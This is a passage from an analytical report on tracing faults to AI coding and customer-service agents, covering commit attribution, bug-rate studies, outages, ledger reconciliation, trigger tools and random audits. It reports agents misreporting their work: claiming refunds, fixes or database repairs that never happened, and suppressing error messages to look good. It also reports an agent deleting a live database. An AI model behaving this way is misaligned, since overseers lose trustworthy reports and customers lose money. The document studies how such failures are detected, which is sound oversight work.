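Searching for only one kind of mark can miss most of an agent's commits. By autumn 2025, Khosravani and Mockus could attribute 850,157 commits to Claude Code, but a search for its own account found only 3.3% of them. Nearly all the rest were identified by a line in the commit message. Developers can delete that line, so the true total is unknown. In April 2026, 21,078 projects contained a settings file for Claude, and 36% of these had no commit with a Claude mark. Their developers may never have used the tool after setting it up, or may have used it without leaving a mark.

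Squashing also has a large effect. OpenAI's Codex opened 814,522 pull requests in a public dataset that ends in July 2025, yet Khosravani and Mockus found only 843 commits with its mark. Claude Code shows the opposite pattern, with 5,137 pull requests in the same dataset, so researchers who count commits are mostly studying different agents from those who count pull requests.

A mark can also overstate an agent's role. Khosravani and Mockus read 146 commits with a genuine agent mark in the message and found that people had written 7 of them, with the agent only as co-author. One of their search rules picked up human authors named Claude. Readers can mistake a mark on a fix for a mark on the bug. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) studies agent marks on commits that security advisories link to. Those commits are mostly fixes, so an agent's name there usually means that it helped to remove the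 flaw.

Khosravani and Mockus propose a standard line in every commit to declare AI involvement, modelled on the "Signed-off-by" line that developers use to certify that they may contribute the code. A more useful record would also include which lines the agent wrote, the model version, and a link to the trajectory. The shop could then use the model version to find its other functions that came from the same model.

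The trajectory for `to_cents` might show that the developer told the agent to use `int`, or that the agent considered rounding and rejected it. Baumann and colleagues' SWE-chat dataset shows that it is practical to link saved code to the session that produced it, at least for developers who agree to it. But trajectories can contain passwords and customers' data, which gives companies a reason to delete them. If the shop deletes trajectories after 90 days, the one from March will be gone by the time the accountant finds the missing cent.

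### What missing marks do to a comparison

Suppose an agent and a group of developers each make 1,000 commits, and 6% of the agent's commits contain a bug, compared with 3% of the developers'. Half of the agent's commits aren't marked as the agent's, so a researcher counts them as human.

| Group, as the researcher sees it | Commits | With a bug | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 500 | 30 | 6% |
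| Human: written by developers | 1,000 | 30 | 3% |
| Human: written by the agent, unmarked | 500 | 30 | 6% |
| Human, total | 1,500 | 60 | 4% |

The researcher measures a ratio of 6% to 4%, or 1.5, when the true ratio is 2. The agent's measured rate is correct, but the people's is too high because the researcher counts the agent's unmarked commits as theirs.

The distortion grows as agents write more of the code.

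| Agent commits without a mark | Ratio, 1,000 agent commits | Ratio, 4,000 agent commits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Half | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 1.4 | 1.1 |

If marked and unmarked commits are equally buggy, missing marks can pull the ratio towards 1 but never past it. If they differ in quality, the ratio can cross 1. Suppose 3% of the marked commits and 9% of the unmarked ones contain a bug, so the agent's overall rate is still 6%. The researcher sees 3% for the agent and 5% for the "humans", a ratio of 0.6, and concludes that the agent is safer. Nobody knows whether developers who remove marks produce better or worse code than those who keep them.

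Missing marks add to the losses from earlier steps. Khosravani and Mockus's keyword search found 82% of bug fixes in a sample of 288 commits. If SZZ traces 67% of those fixes correctly and half of the bug-introducing commits carry a mark, a researcher can attribute 0.82 × 0.67 × 0.5 ≈ 27% of the agent's repaired bugs to the agent, assuming the three losses are independent.

### Do agents' changes need more repairs than people's?

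Three studies from 2026 give conflicting answers.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the odds of a confirmed fix within 30 days of merging were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for people's. To identify these fixes, they first listed later fixes in the same project that touched at least one of the same files, and 22.9% of the agents' pull requests had one. A language model then read each pair and judged whether the later change corrected the earlier one, which reduced the share to 4.5%. On a sample of the agents' pairs, the model agreed with a human annotator about as well as two human annotators agreed with each other.

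The comparison with people used agent and human pull requests from the same period. Of 2,012 agent pull requests, 3.68% needed a confirmed fix, compared with 2.34% of 4,063 human ones, a difference of about 13 per 1,000. Comparing the two groups within each project gives an agent-to-human ratio of 1.62 (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The ratio falls to 1.41 when every candidate fix is counted, which makes sense if unrelated fixes dilute the difference.

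Khosravani and Mockus got the opposite result. For every bug fix by a person, they checked whether an agent had made the previous commit to the same file. They then divided the share of fixes that followed an agent's commit by the agent's share of all commits in the project, so a ratio of 1 means that agents precede bug fixes as often as chance would predict. The ratio was 0.33 for Claude Code, 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider.

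Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that agent pull requests were no more likely than human ones to introduce bugs. They took 2,275 merged pull requests of each kind from the same Python projects and periods, and used the SZZ algorithm to find those that had introduced bugs. The share was slightly lower for agents in each of four stages of the projects' use of agents. The difference was statistically significant only in the last stage, and negligible in size even there.

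| | Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Khosravani and Mockus | Mazloomzadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of a bug | Confirmed fix within 30 days | Agent made the last commit to the file before a fix | SZZ traces a later fix to the change |
| Whose fixes count | Anyone's | People's only | Anyone's |
| Agent work | Pull requests, December 2024 to June 2025 | Commits to autumn 2025 | Pull requests to November 2025 |
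| Agents compared with people | 1.62 times the odds | 0.33 to 0.56 times the chance level | Similar or slightly lower |

The third row may explain much of the conflict. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also recorded who made each confirmed fix. People made only 27.4% of the fixes to agents' work, because the same agent usually repaired its own, but they made 89.1% of the fixes to human work. If we count only the fixes by people, the two rates become roughly

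$$3.68\% \times 0.274 \approx 1.0\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2.34\% \times 0.891 \approx 2.1\%,$$

a ratio of about 0.5. Data in which agents' work needs more repairs can therefore produce a ratio well under 1, in the same range as Khosravani and Mockus's figures, if the count leaves out agents' repairs. This is only a rough check. The agents' share comes from a set of 4,505 pull requests, more than twice the 2,012 behind their rate, and only 63 of the 4,505 were by Claude Code.

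Khosravani and Mockus call these ratios the weakest evidence among their measures of quality. Between 15% and 46% of recent commits were missing from their data, so the previous commit they saw was often not the real one. They compared their method with ordinary line-by-line SZZ on 357 cases, and the two agreed in 99% on whether an agent or a person was responsible. This is weak support for their method, because SZZ attributed only 1.1% of the cases to an agent, and a method that always answered "person" would have agreed with it 98.9% of the time.

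The researchers also counted how often developers reverted commits, which doesn't depend on tracing. Developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of people's. In the OpenHands comparison, they reverted 1.38% of the agent's commits and 1.03% of people's. Reverts are rare for both agents and people, and counting them misses bugs that developers fix with a new commit.

SZZ's inaccuracy weakens the third study. In the earlier example, the agent and the developers each made 1,000 changes, and 6% of the agent's and 3% of the developers' had bugs. If SZZ finds 67% of the buggy changes, and 61% of the changes it flags are clean, it flags about 87 of the agent's changes and 68 of the developers', assuming that the false flags are spread evenly across the clean changes. The ratio between them shrinks from 2 to about 1.3. A difference as small as the one Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found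 could easily disappear.

The type of work could lower the ratio further. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that agents most commonly worked on documentation, dependency updates and tests, and a documentation change is very unlikely to break a program. They matched agent and human pull requests by project and period, but not by task. They also acknowledge that some of the "human" pull requests may contain unmarked agent work.

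The first study seems the most reliable of the three because it checked each fix against the change and included repairs by agents. It suggests that agents' merged changes in 2025 needed somewhat more repairs in the first month. It provides little evidence about faults that take longer to appear, like the one in `to_cents`. None of the samples extends beyond November 2025, so all three studies measure agents that ran on much weaker models than people use now.

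### Security flaws with an agent's mark

Khosravani and Mockus compared rates of ordinary bugs, while Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* publicly lists individual security flaws that coding agents and other AI tools introduced. It traces each flaw from symptom to author, starting with an advisory, a public notice describing the flaw. The software looks for the commit that fixed the flaw, runs an SZZ-style trace on the security-relevant files, and checks the resulting commits for the marks of 40 AI tools. A language model then reads the fix and each marked commit and decides whether that commit introduced the flaw.

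By March 2026, the project had 74 confirmed cases among 43,849 advisories, according to ThreatCluster's *AI Code Tools Linked to Increased Vulnerabilities in Software*, which summarises a report in The Register. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* reports that 14 of the 74 were critical and 25 were high in severity. The project's dashboard has also shown 78 cases among 46,831 advisories, with coverage to 24 March.

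The 78 cases traced to AI tools are 0.17% of the 46,831 advisories, but that share understates the tools' role in security flaws. Only 24% of the advisories had a fix for the software to trace, so it could have examined at most about 11,200, which raises the share to 0.7%. It misses further cases because a trace can lead to the wrong commit and can't identify an AI tool that leaves no mark. Security flaws also typically take years to surface, so most of those in code from 2025 have presumably not reached an advisory yet.

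Hanqing Zhao, who founded the project, told The Register that the 74 cases are a lower bound and that the other advisories don't necessarily involve human-written code (quoted in ThreatCluster's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*). He estimates that the true number is five to ten times higher, or 400 to 700 cases (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*). He bases this on projects such as OpenClaw, which has more than 300 advisories and relies heavily on AI-written code. His team could confirm only about 20 cases there because the developers had removed most of the marks of AI authorship. OpenClaw is an unusual project, so the multiplier is an informed guess.

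Even the lower bound depends on the confirmed cases being right. According to the project's description of its method, the model may misjudge borderline cases.

The list shouldn't serve as a ranking of tools either. Claude Code accounted for 27 of the 35 cases in March, but Zhao points out that it always signs its commits, whereas Copilot's suggestions inside an editor leave no trace. So the tool that marks its work most consistently looks the worst, which gives its users a reason to remove the marks.

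The monthly counts rose from 6 in January to 15 in February and 35 in March. Part of the rise must come from growth in use, since Zhao said Claude Code alone had recently accounted for over 4% of public commits on GitHub. Without the number of marked commits that could have contained a flaw, the rise doesn't show that the code is getting worse.

### Outages

An outage has a start time, which makes it easier to find the change that caused it. Engineers list everything that changed shortly beforehand, such as new code, altered settings and commands run on the live system, and undo the most likely cause. If the service recovers, they have good evidence that this change was responsible and can look for its author.

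Timing alone is weak evidence, however, especially where agents write most of the code. Suppose the shop puts 20 changes live every day, at random times, and its agent wrote 16 of them. If outages had nothing to do with these changes, the chance of an agent's change in the hour before any given outage would still be

$$1 - e^{-16/24} \approx 49\%.$$

For the same reason, an agent that writes 80% of the changes and causes 80% of the outages is no worse per change than the developers.

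An agent can also cause an outage without committing any code, for example by deleting a live database with a command. SZZ cannot trace such an outage, so investigators depend on the command log. That log may show only the account that ran each command, which could belong to the engineer who started the agent.

How firmly an outage can be attributed to an agent depends on what the investigators have.

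| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's change went live shortly before | The agent may be involved | Coincidence |
| Undoing the change ended the outage | The change caused it, or at least triggered it | Who decided on the change |
| The trajectory shows the agent choosing the action unprompted | The decision was the agent's | Why it had permission |

People often disagree about the last entry. If an agent deletes a database that nobody meant it to be able to delete, the company can call this user error because an engineer gave the agent too much access. A newspaper can call it an AI outage because the agent chose to delete the database, even if both accept the same facts. A useful incident report would list the command, the permissions and the instructions separately, so that readers could judge whether a person with the same access would have done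 the same thing.

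## Which signals of failure do not depend on the user?

Tracing a fault to an agent starts with a symptom, and so far the symptom has mostly had to come from a person who noticed it. The kettle customer may not notice for weeks that her refund is missing, but the shop could find out the same day because its ledger shows no payment. The missing ledger entry is an outcome signal, which is evidence of failure that comes from the state of the world or later events rather than from the user's reaction.

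Outcome signals differ mostly in how long they take to arrive.

| Delay | What the shop compares | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | The agent's claim with the ledger | The refund never went out |
| Minutes | The ledger entry with the refund policy | The refund broke the rules |
| Days | The ledger with the bank's and the warehouse's records | The refund bounced, or the kettle never came back |
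| Months | The shop's records with what auditors and outsiders find | The kettle had arrived intact |

### Comparing the claim with the ledger

The fastest check has four steps, and a program can run all of them when the chat closes.

1. Extract the claim. A small language model reads the agent's messages and fills in a form with the order number, the amount and the time.
2. Query the ledger for refunds on that order since the chat began. The program uses its own access to the ledger and ignores whatever the agent's payment tool returned.
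3. Compare the claim with the entries.
4. Flag any difference, and keep the chat out of the "resolved" count until somebody has settled it.

The last three steps fit in a few lines of Python.

```python
def check_refund(claim, ledger):
    entries = ledger.refunds(order=claim.order, since=claim.chat_start)
    if not entries:
        return "flag: no refund"
    if len(entries) > 1:
        return "flag: more than one refund"
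    if entries[0].amount != claim.amount:
        return "flag: wrong amount"
    return "match"
```

For the kettle, the program finds no entries and returns "flag: no refund", however pleased the customer is or confident the agent sounds. Detectors that use the conversation text are easier to fool. When Advani rewrote admissions of failure in a confident style, text classifiers and AI judges changed their verdicts in roughly 20–25% of cases.

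*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), which tested 19 models on business tasks, recommends checking the system after every change an agent reports. In 290 runs, a model broke the benchmark's rules and also made a false claim, most often that a change had gone through when the system had refused it. A clear refusal helps, since Gemini 2.5 Flash relayed every explicit error in Sethi and colleagues' test, but it doesn't guarantee an honest report.

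The check for failure has to run outside the agent. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) studied ten agents on command-line tasks and found that they tried to verify their work more than 99% of the time. They still missed nearly four in ten wrong solutions and repaired only about half of those they caught.

There is much less evidence from agents in live use. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) examined ten fixes that agents in a production system said they had made to its code. A program checked whether each named piece of code existed and whether other code called it. Four of the ten claims failed, though in two of those the agent had named the wrong location, so a fix may have existed elsewhere. Ten claims from one system aren't enough to estimate how often agents misreport fixes, but they show that a simple mechanical check can find problems in production.

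Extraction is the weakest step. An agent that writes "you'll see it on your card soon" has promised a refund without using the word, and any claim the program misses is never checked against the ledger. The shop could avoid much of this problem by having its own software send the sentence "We have refunded $48" only once the ledger entry exists.

The comparison also can't detect when the agent wrongly refuses a refund, because the agent doesn't claim to have issued one and the ledger doesn't contain one.

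### Checking too early

A program that checks an agent's refund claims against the payment ledger can raise false alarms when the ledger is slow to record payments. Suppose the agent claims 1,000 refunds, 50 of the claims are false, and 1% of the genuine refunds reach the ledger only after the program has checked. The program then raises 50 correct flags and about 10 wrong ones, a precision of about 84%. If a better agent makes only one false claim in 1,000, there are still about 10 wrong flags but only one correct one, and precision falls to 9%. Staff might start ignoring the flags as the agent improves. Checking the ledger again an hour later, before anyone sees the flags, removes most of the wrong ones.

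Checking early can also give false reassurance. *Incident-Arena* (2026) gave an agent a database fault to repair and had an outside process bring the fault back about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had fixed the fault after a test write to the database happened to succeed before the fault returned. The benchmark's checks of the final state rejected all 11 reports. When the fault stayed fixed, all 17 runs ended in a real repair and a correct report.

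In the shop, this problem can also appear later. The payment service may accept a refund and then reverse it two days later because the customer's bank has closed the card account. The ledger would match the claim on the day of the chat but not afterwards, so checking it once right after the action isn't enough.

### The refund that should not have gone out

Suppose another customer asks for a refund on a kettle he bought eight months ago. The shop's limit is 30 days, but the agent issues the refund and tells him so. The agent's statement matches the ledger, and the customer is delighted.

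The tool may not stop the agent either. *trajectory-judge* (2026) describes a simulated refund tool that checks whether the order exists, whether it already has a refund, and whether the amount is positive and no larger than the order total, but not whether the customer is eligible. Permissive tools like this are convenient for staff who know the policy.

The remedy is to test conditions that must hold after every refund. *AgentEval* (2026) suggests asking whether the money moved exactly once, whether the agent changed only the authorised order, and whether it obtained a trusted answer before acting if ownership was unclear. For the shop, the conditions might be:

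- The order belongs to the customer who asked.
- The purchase falls within the return window.
- The amount equals the price on the order, minus any restocking fee.

The third condition would also catch the toaster refund that is a cent short, as long as the program reads the price from the order and doesn't convert it with `to_cents`.

Benchmarks can catch more failures because their designers know the correct result. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compares the final database with an expected state in each of 507 business cases, which exposes ineligible refunds, duplicate tickets and missing compensation records. A real shop has no expected state to compare against, so it can check only for violations of its rules, which cover only the failures that the people who wrote them thought of.

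Fixed rules still catch known defects very reliably. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) planted four kinds of defect, such as an outdated snapshot, in reports on computer networks. Two AI verifiers accepted all 24 faulty reports, and a rule-based checker rejected all 24. The researchers wrote the rules for exactly those defects, so the result does not show how well the rules would catch new ones.

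A correct final state can hide a failure. In a banking task from *CXBench* (2026), the outcome check confirms that the agent filed the right dispute, but not that it first gave the customer the required disclosures. An agent that skips the eligibility check and refunds a customer who happens to be eligible also leaves correct records, but it will do the same for the next customer, who may not be eligible.

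All of these comparisons can fail if they use the wrong order number. *CARE* (2026) describes a conversation with a production customer-service agent in which a customer had paid for an order that was never confirmed. The agent's software kept supplying an outdated order number, the agent displayed that order, and the customer confirmed it. The chat ended with a transfer to a human, and nobody had checked the order the customer meant. A ledger query using the outdated number would have looked up the wrong order and might well have found no problem with it.

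Rules also raise false alarms when the reason for an exception exists only in the chat. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) tested agents' actions against written rules and counted 22 runs with false alarms. In 15 of them, the user had approved the recipient of a payment or message in ordinary prose, but the recipient was not on the approved list. Two of the 22 runs also contained real errors that the rules caught, including a payment to a placeholder account number.

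A false alarm does less damage if the agent can respond to it. In an early version of the monitor that Kaynar and colleagues built, a language model rejected answers it classified as invented. Of its 118 rejections, 39 were of correct answers and 46 were of wrong ones. The later version relied mainly on code and let the agent revise and resubmit once, so a wrong rejection usually added one turn. For refunds, this works only if the check runs before the money is sent.

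### Signals within days

Over the next few days, other organizations' records begin to reflect what happened. These records are valuable because the agent can't write to the bank's records, and a bug in the shop's software doesn't affect them.

Reconciliation means matching two such records line by line. Totals are quicker to compare, but errors can cancel out. If 50 customers get no refund and 50 others get theirs twice, the total is correct even though 100 refunds are wrong.

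The shop can also list the events that should follow each refund and raise an alarm when one doesn't happen by its deadline.

| Expected event | Source | Deadline | Possible meaning if it never comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund entry | Ledger | 1 hour | The agent never issued the refund |
| Confirmation of payment | Payment provider's daily file | 2 days | The card account was closed |
| Money leaves the account | Bank statement | 5 days | The provider lost the payment |
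| Cracked kettle arrives | Warehouse scan | 21 days | The customer kept it |

Starting the clock at the agent's claim again leaves out customers whom the agent wrongly refused. If it starts at the customer's request, the shop can require every request to end in a refund, a replacement or a refusal with a written reason, and then check the reasons.

This kind of monitoring also produces false alarms. Parcels get lost and warehouse staff forget to scan them, so a missing kettle is weak evidence that the refund was a mistake. The shop shouldn't count an alarm as a failure until someone has investigated it.

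Reopened cases and reversed transactions also appear within days, but only some are independent of the user. A customer who reopens a chat gives the same signal as one who complains. An accountant who corrects a ledger entry, or an employee who reopens a case because the payment bounced, has found the problem without the customer.

Both signals are vulnerable to confounding, where something other than the agents' quality causes a difference between them. If the shop gives its new agent the complicated refunds and its old agent the simple ones, the new agent will have more reversals even if it is better. Assigning refunds to the two agents at random solves this.

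### Signals within months

Some failures show up only when someone examines many cases together or when they affect an outsider. A stock count might find 370 returned kettles when the records imply 400. An auditor might notice that one customer has received nine refunds for cracked kettles. The manufacturer might reject the shop's warranty claims because the returned kettles work perfectly. No earlier check could have caught this last problem, because none of the shop's records showed whether a kettle was cracked.

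Third parties notice only the failures that affect them, and to report one they have to know whom to contact. When the agent in Wang and colleagues' example removed a stranger from a waitlist, the stranger would have had to work out that an agent was responsible, or at least complain to the company that ran the list.

Signals that arrive later take more work to collect. A ledger query takes a fraction of a second, but an auditor who spends ten minutes on each of 1,000 refunds needs about 167 hours, so companies usually audit a sample.

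The records may have changed by the time anyone checks them. If the kettle customer complains after five weeks and an employee refunds her $48, an auditor in month six will see the refund on the order and may conclude that the agent told the truth. The shop needs a copy of the ledger from the time of the chat. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) shows that operators can keep such copies. Its customer-support agent reads live records in production, and for later tests its developers replay past chats against a full export of the customer's records from the time of each chat.

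Full exports contain a lot of personal data, however, and keeping them for a year just to check refunds is hard to justify. A table with one row per claim, listing the order number, amount, time, ledger result and model version, would be enough to connect a late discovery to the agent. The shop could then delete the chats on its usual schedule and still count the agent's mistakes, though it could no longer find out why the agent made them.

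### How hospitals search their records for harm

Hospitals had this problem long before AI agents. They relied on staff to report harm to patients, and staff reported very little of it. Researchers found much more by searching patients' records for signs of harm.

The best-known method is the Global Trigger Tool, which the Institute for Healthcare Improvement developed in 2003. Reviewers, usually nurses and pharmacists, search the records of discharged patients for triggers, such as an order to stop a medication, an abnormal laboratory result or the use of an antidote. When they find one, they investigate whether the patient was harmed, and a doctor has to confirm the result.

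*'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared the tool with voluntary reporting and with the Patient Safety Indicators, which search the codes that hospitals assign to each stay for billing and administration. The study covered 795 patients from three large American hospitals. At one hospital, a team also reviewed everything known about each patient, which gave a reference for judging how many affected patients each method had found.

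| Method | Harmful events found, three hospitals | Share of affected patients found, one hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Global Trigger Tool | 354 | 94.9% |
| Patient Safety Indicators | 35 | 5.8% |
| Voluntary reports | 4 | 0% |

Classen and colleagues report 393 events in total, exactly the sum of the three counts. Either no two methods found the same event, or the researchers counted some events twice. In both cases, voluntary reports found about 1% of the events. All three hospitals already had extensive safety programmes, so results at an average hospital might differ. The institute that developed the tool paid for part of the study, and all the authors had links to that institute.

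The US health department's inspector general, which has no stake in the tool, reached a similar conclusion. Its *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* estimated that incident reports captured 14% of the harm to Medicare patients discharged in October 2008. For 61% of the events, staff hadn't thought the harm was reportable. The other 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but hadn't this time.

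A later study of patients discharged in October 2018 found that hospitals were capturing a larger share of patient harm. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* describes how investigators identified the harm through a two-stage review of the medical records of 770 randomly chosen patients. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* then checked which of the events the hospitals knew about. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 49% of the 266 events were missing from the hospitals' systems, and another 16% were unclear. That leaves about 35% that the hospitals had definitely captured, compared with 14% a decade earlier.

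The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the earlier one covers incident reports and the later one includes other kinds of surveillance. Of the 94 events that hospitals captured, reviews of medical records flagged 54% and real-time monitoring of patients flagged 40%, and neither method depends on someone filing a report.

Triggers cause many false alarms. *Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients* (Gutiérrez-Mendoza, Manias and Nicholson, 2025) reviewed 100 studies. In the ten that reported predictive values for the Global Trigger Tool, an average of 54.5% of patients with a trigger had suffered harm. Two-thirds of the 100 studies reported no predictive values, so this average comes from a small and perhaps unrepresentative group. A false alarm rate near one half is tolerable here because a trained reviewer reads the record before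 anyone counts an event.

A company could write a similar list of triggers for its agents:

- A person changes a record within a week of the agent changing it.
- Somebody restores a file from backup after an agent has worked in that folder.
- A payment tool returns "ok" without a refund number.
- The same order receives a second refund.

The third trigger would have found the kettle refund if the payment tool failed quietly. If the agent never called the tool, there would be no response to check, and the shop would need the ledger comparison to find the failure.

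Trigger tools can find only what somebody has written down, so Classen and colleagues treat their own count as a minimum. This is a bigger problem with agents, because an agent writes much of its own record. Triggers should therefore come mainly from systems the agent can't edit, such as backups, payment files and access logs.

### Using an early measure to predict a late one

A company deciding whether to switch to a new agent can't wait a year for the audit. But it can measure ledger mismatches in a week, and past data may show how such early measures relate to the errors that auditors find later. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) gives the conditions under which early measures, or surrogates, correctly predict a late outcome.

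Let $Y$ be the late outcome, here whether a full audit finds an error in the chat within a year. Let $S$ be the early measures and $W$ the agent that handled the chat, with $W = 1$ for the new one. The method needs two sets of data. Last year's chats have $S$ and $Y$, and this week's experiment has $W$ and $S$. The surrogate index is the average late outcome in the old data for each value of the early measures,

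$$\mu(s) = E[\,Y \mid S = s\,],$$

and the estimated effect of the new agent is the difference in the average index between the two groups of the experiment,

$$\tau = E[\,\mu(S) \mid W = 1\,] - E[\,\mu(S) \mid W = 0\,].$$

The full version also adjusts for characteristics that the agent can't affect, such as the price of the item. The following figures are invented.

| Signals in the first week | Later found to contain an error (past chats) | Old agent's chats | New agent's chats |
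|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger mismatch | 90% | 5% | 3% |
| Reopened, no mismatch | 20% | 5% | 3% |
| Neither | 2% | 90% | 94% |

The index is 0.05 × 90% + 0.05 × 20% + 0.90 × 2% = 7.3% for the old agent and 5.2% for the new one. The shop would predict that switching lowers the error rate by about 2.1 percentage points, a year before any audit could confirm it.

Athey and colleagues need three assumptions to estimate a change's effect on late outcomes from early measures. The first is that the groups in the experiment are comparable, which random assignment ensures. The second is that early measures and late outcomes are related in the same way in the old data as in the experiment. The third and most demanding is surrogacy, which requires the change to affect the late outcome only through the early measures. For chats with the same early signals, the expected number of later errors must be the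 same whichever agent handled them.

That assumption fails if the new agent is simply more generous. Suppose it has stopped checking the 30-day limit. Customers who receive refunds they aren't entitled to don't reopen their chats, and the ledger matches what the agent told them. These errors all fall into the "neither" row, where the true error rate rises from 2% to, say, 6%. The new agent's real error rate is then

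$$0.03 \times 90\% + 0.03 \times 20\% + 0.94 \times 6\% \approx 8.9\%,$$

which is worse than the old agent's 7.3%, although the index predicted an improvement. The prediction has the wrong sign as soon as the error rate in quiet chats exceeds about 4.3%.

Coding agents could produce the same reversal. If a company uses first-week crashes as its early measure, an agent that writes code to suppress error messages will look excellent while the program keeps storing wrong data.

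The method is safer when the early measures cover more of the routes to harm. Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertiser who predicts purchases from clicks. A misleading advertisement gets many clicks and sells nothing, so also measuring the time people spend on the website would reduce the error. The shop could similarly add the check of the return window to $S$. But the two data sets can't be used to test whether surrogacy holds, because neither contains both $W$ and $Y$.

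The old data can also understate the error rate in quiet chats, because few companies audit every chat and staff are much more likely to investigate one that a customer has reopened. If staff checked only a tenth of the quiet chats and found errors in a fifth of those, the recorded errors would amount to 2% of all quiet chats, but the true rate could be near 20%. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops a version of the method for a related problem, in which some unmeasured factor influences both the early measures and the late outcome.

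Athey and colleagues tested the method on data from a job-training programme in California, where researchers had followed participants for nine years. They estimated the programme's long-term effect on employment from the first six quarters of data at one location and the relation between early and late outcomes at three others. The estimate was close to the actual effect, and its standard error was 35% smaller than that of an estimate based on the late outcomes themselves.

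Online platforms have the most experience with the problem. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with experts from 15 of them. Participants mostly agreed that short-term and long-term effects rarely have opposite signs. At Netflix, for example, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 experiments.

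That is reassuring about outcomes such as whether people keep using a service, but much less so about hidden errors, because the platforms' long-term outcomes are also user behavior and an unnoticed failure might not affect them at all. The exceptions in the report also tend to involve quality. When Facebook switched off some of its quality filters, mainly those against clickbait, for a random group of users, their activity was higher after a month and lower after two years. When Bing deliberately made its search results worse, users put more effort into refining their queries and only gradually came back less often.

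Sigerson and colleagues also warn against optimising the early measure. In the shop, a team rewarded for fewer ledger mismatches could reduce them by having the agent avoid stating amounts. The past relation between mismatches and errors would then no longer hold.

Their main advice is to run at least a few long experiments, because nothing else can show whether an early measure predicts the late one. The shop could leave a random 5% of refund chats with the old agent for a year and audit both groups. If the new agent is better, the customers left with the old one get worse service. The provider may also replace or withdraw either model during the year, and the shop would then be measuring a series of agents instead of one change. A single experiment also wouldn't settle the matter for every later change, because participants found that an index works best for the kind of change it was learned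 from. An index based on rewording the agent's instructions could be badly wrong about a switch to a different model.

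## How can undiscovered failures be counted?

Outcome signals can reveal particular failures, but not how many remain. Estimating that number requires checking work that nobody has complained about. If the shop's agent finished 10,000 tasks last month and users correctly flagged 36 of them as failures, the true total could be 40 or 4,000.

### A random audit

An expert picks 500 of the 10,000 tasks at random, checks each one and finds 15 failures. That is 3%, which suggests about 300 failures in all. Another random 500 would have given a somewhat different number, so the estimate needs an interval. With $\hat p$ as the share found, $n$ as the number of tasks audited and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, Wilson's formula, which works well for small shares, is

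$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

Here it gives 1.8% to 4.9%, or about 180 to 490 failures. Users therefore flagged somewhere between 7% and 20% of them.

The interval's width depends on how many tasks the expert audits and hardly at all on how many the agent did. Auditing 2,000 tasks and finding 60 failures would narrow it to 2.3%–3.8%. At half an hour per task, the audit would take 1,000 hours instead of 250.

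An audit that finds no failures also gives an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is $p$, the chance that 500 random tasks contain no failure is $(1-p)^{500}$, which drops to 5% when $p$ is about 3/500, or 0.6%. So there could be up to 60 failures among the 10,000 tasks. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" (the limit is $3/n$) to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Drug-safety specialists also apply it to subgroups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If only 50 of the 500 tasks were contract drafts, the upper limit for contracts would be 6%.

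*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the search was before interpreting a count of zero. If an expert recognises only half of the failures she looks at, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles from 0.6% to 1.2%.

Auditors can also mislead themselves by watching the result as it comes in. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) simulated 200 audits of up to 3,000 tasks each and recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every task. Every interval contained the true rate in only 53.5% of the audits. An auditor who stops as soon as the result looks good can therefore be wrong far more often than 5% of the time. The paper's alternative is a wider interval designed to stay valid however often the auditor checks. In 99.5% of the audits, every one of these wider intervals contained the true rate.

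### When the auditor makes mistakes

So far the expert has been nearly perfect. If she catches a share $s$ of real failures and correctly passes a share $t$ of good tasks, the true rate is

$$\frac{\hat p + t - 1}{s + t - 1}.$$

With $s$ = 80% and $t$ = 99%, the 3% she found corresponds to a true rate of 2.5%. If she passes only 97% of good work, the formula gives zero, because she would flag about 15 of 500 tasks, or 3%, even if all were done perfectly. When failures are rare, false alarms distort the count more than misses do.

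False alarms are a serious problem for AI auditors. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) gave 12 models short pieces of chip-design code and asked whether each was correct. GPT-5.4 missed only 3.5% of the faulty pieces but rejected 28.9% of the correct ones. At those rates, it would flag about 290 of the 300 failures in the shop's 10,000 tasks, along with about 2,800 good tasks. Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected only 1.8% of the correct pieces, but it would still flag about 175 good tasks.

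The formula could correct for this if a judge's error rates were stable, but they aren't. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of three AI judges grading web agents. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of successful runs among the shortest third of trajectories, and 18% to 48% among the longest. Using error rates measured on short tasks would therefore make an agent that works in long runs look much worse than it is.

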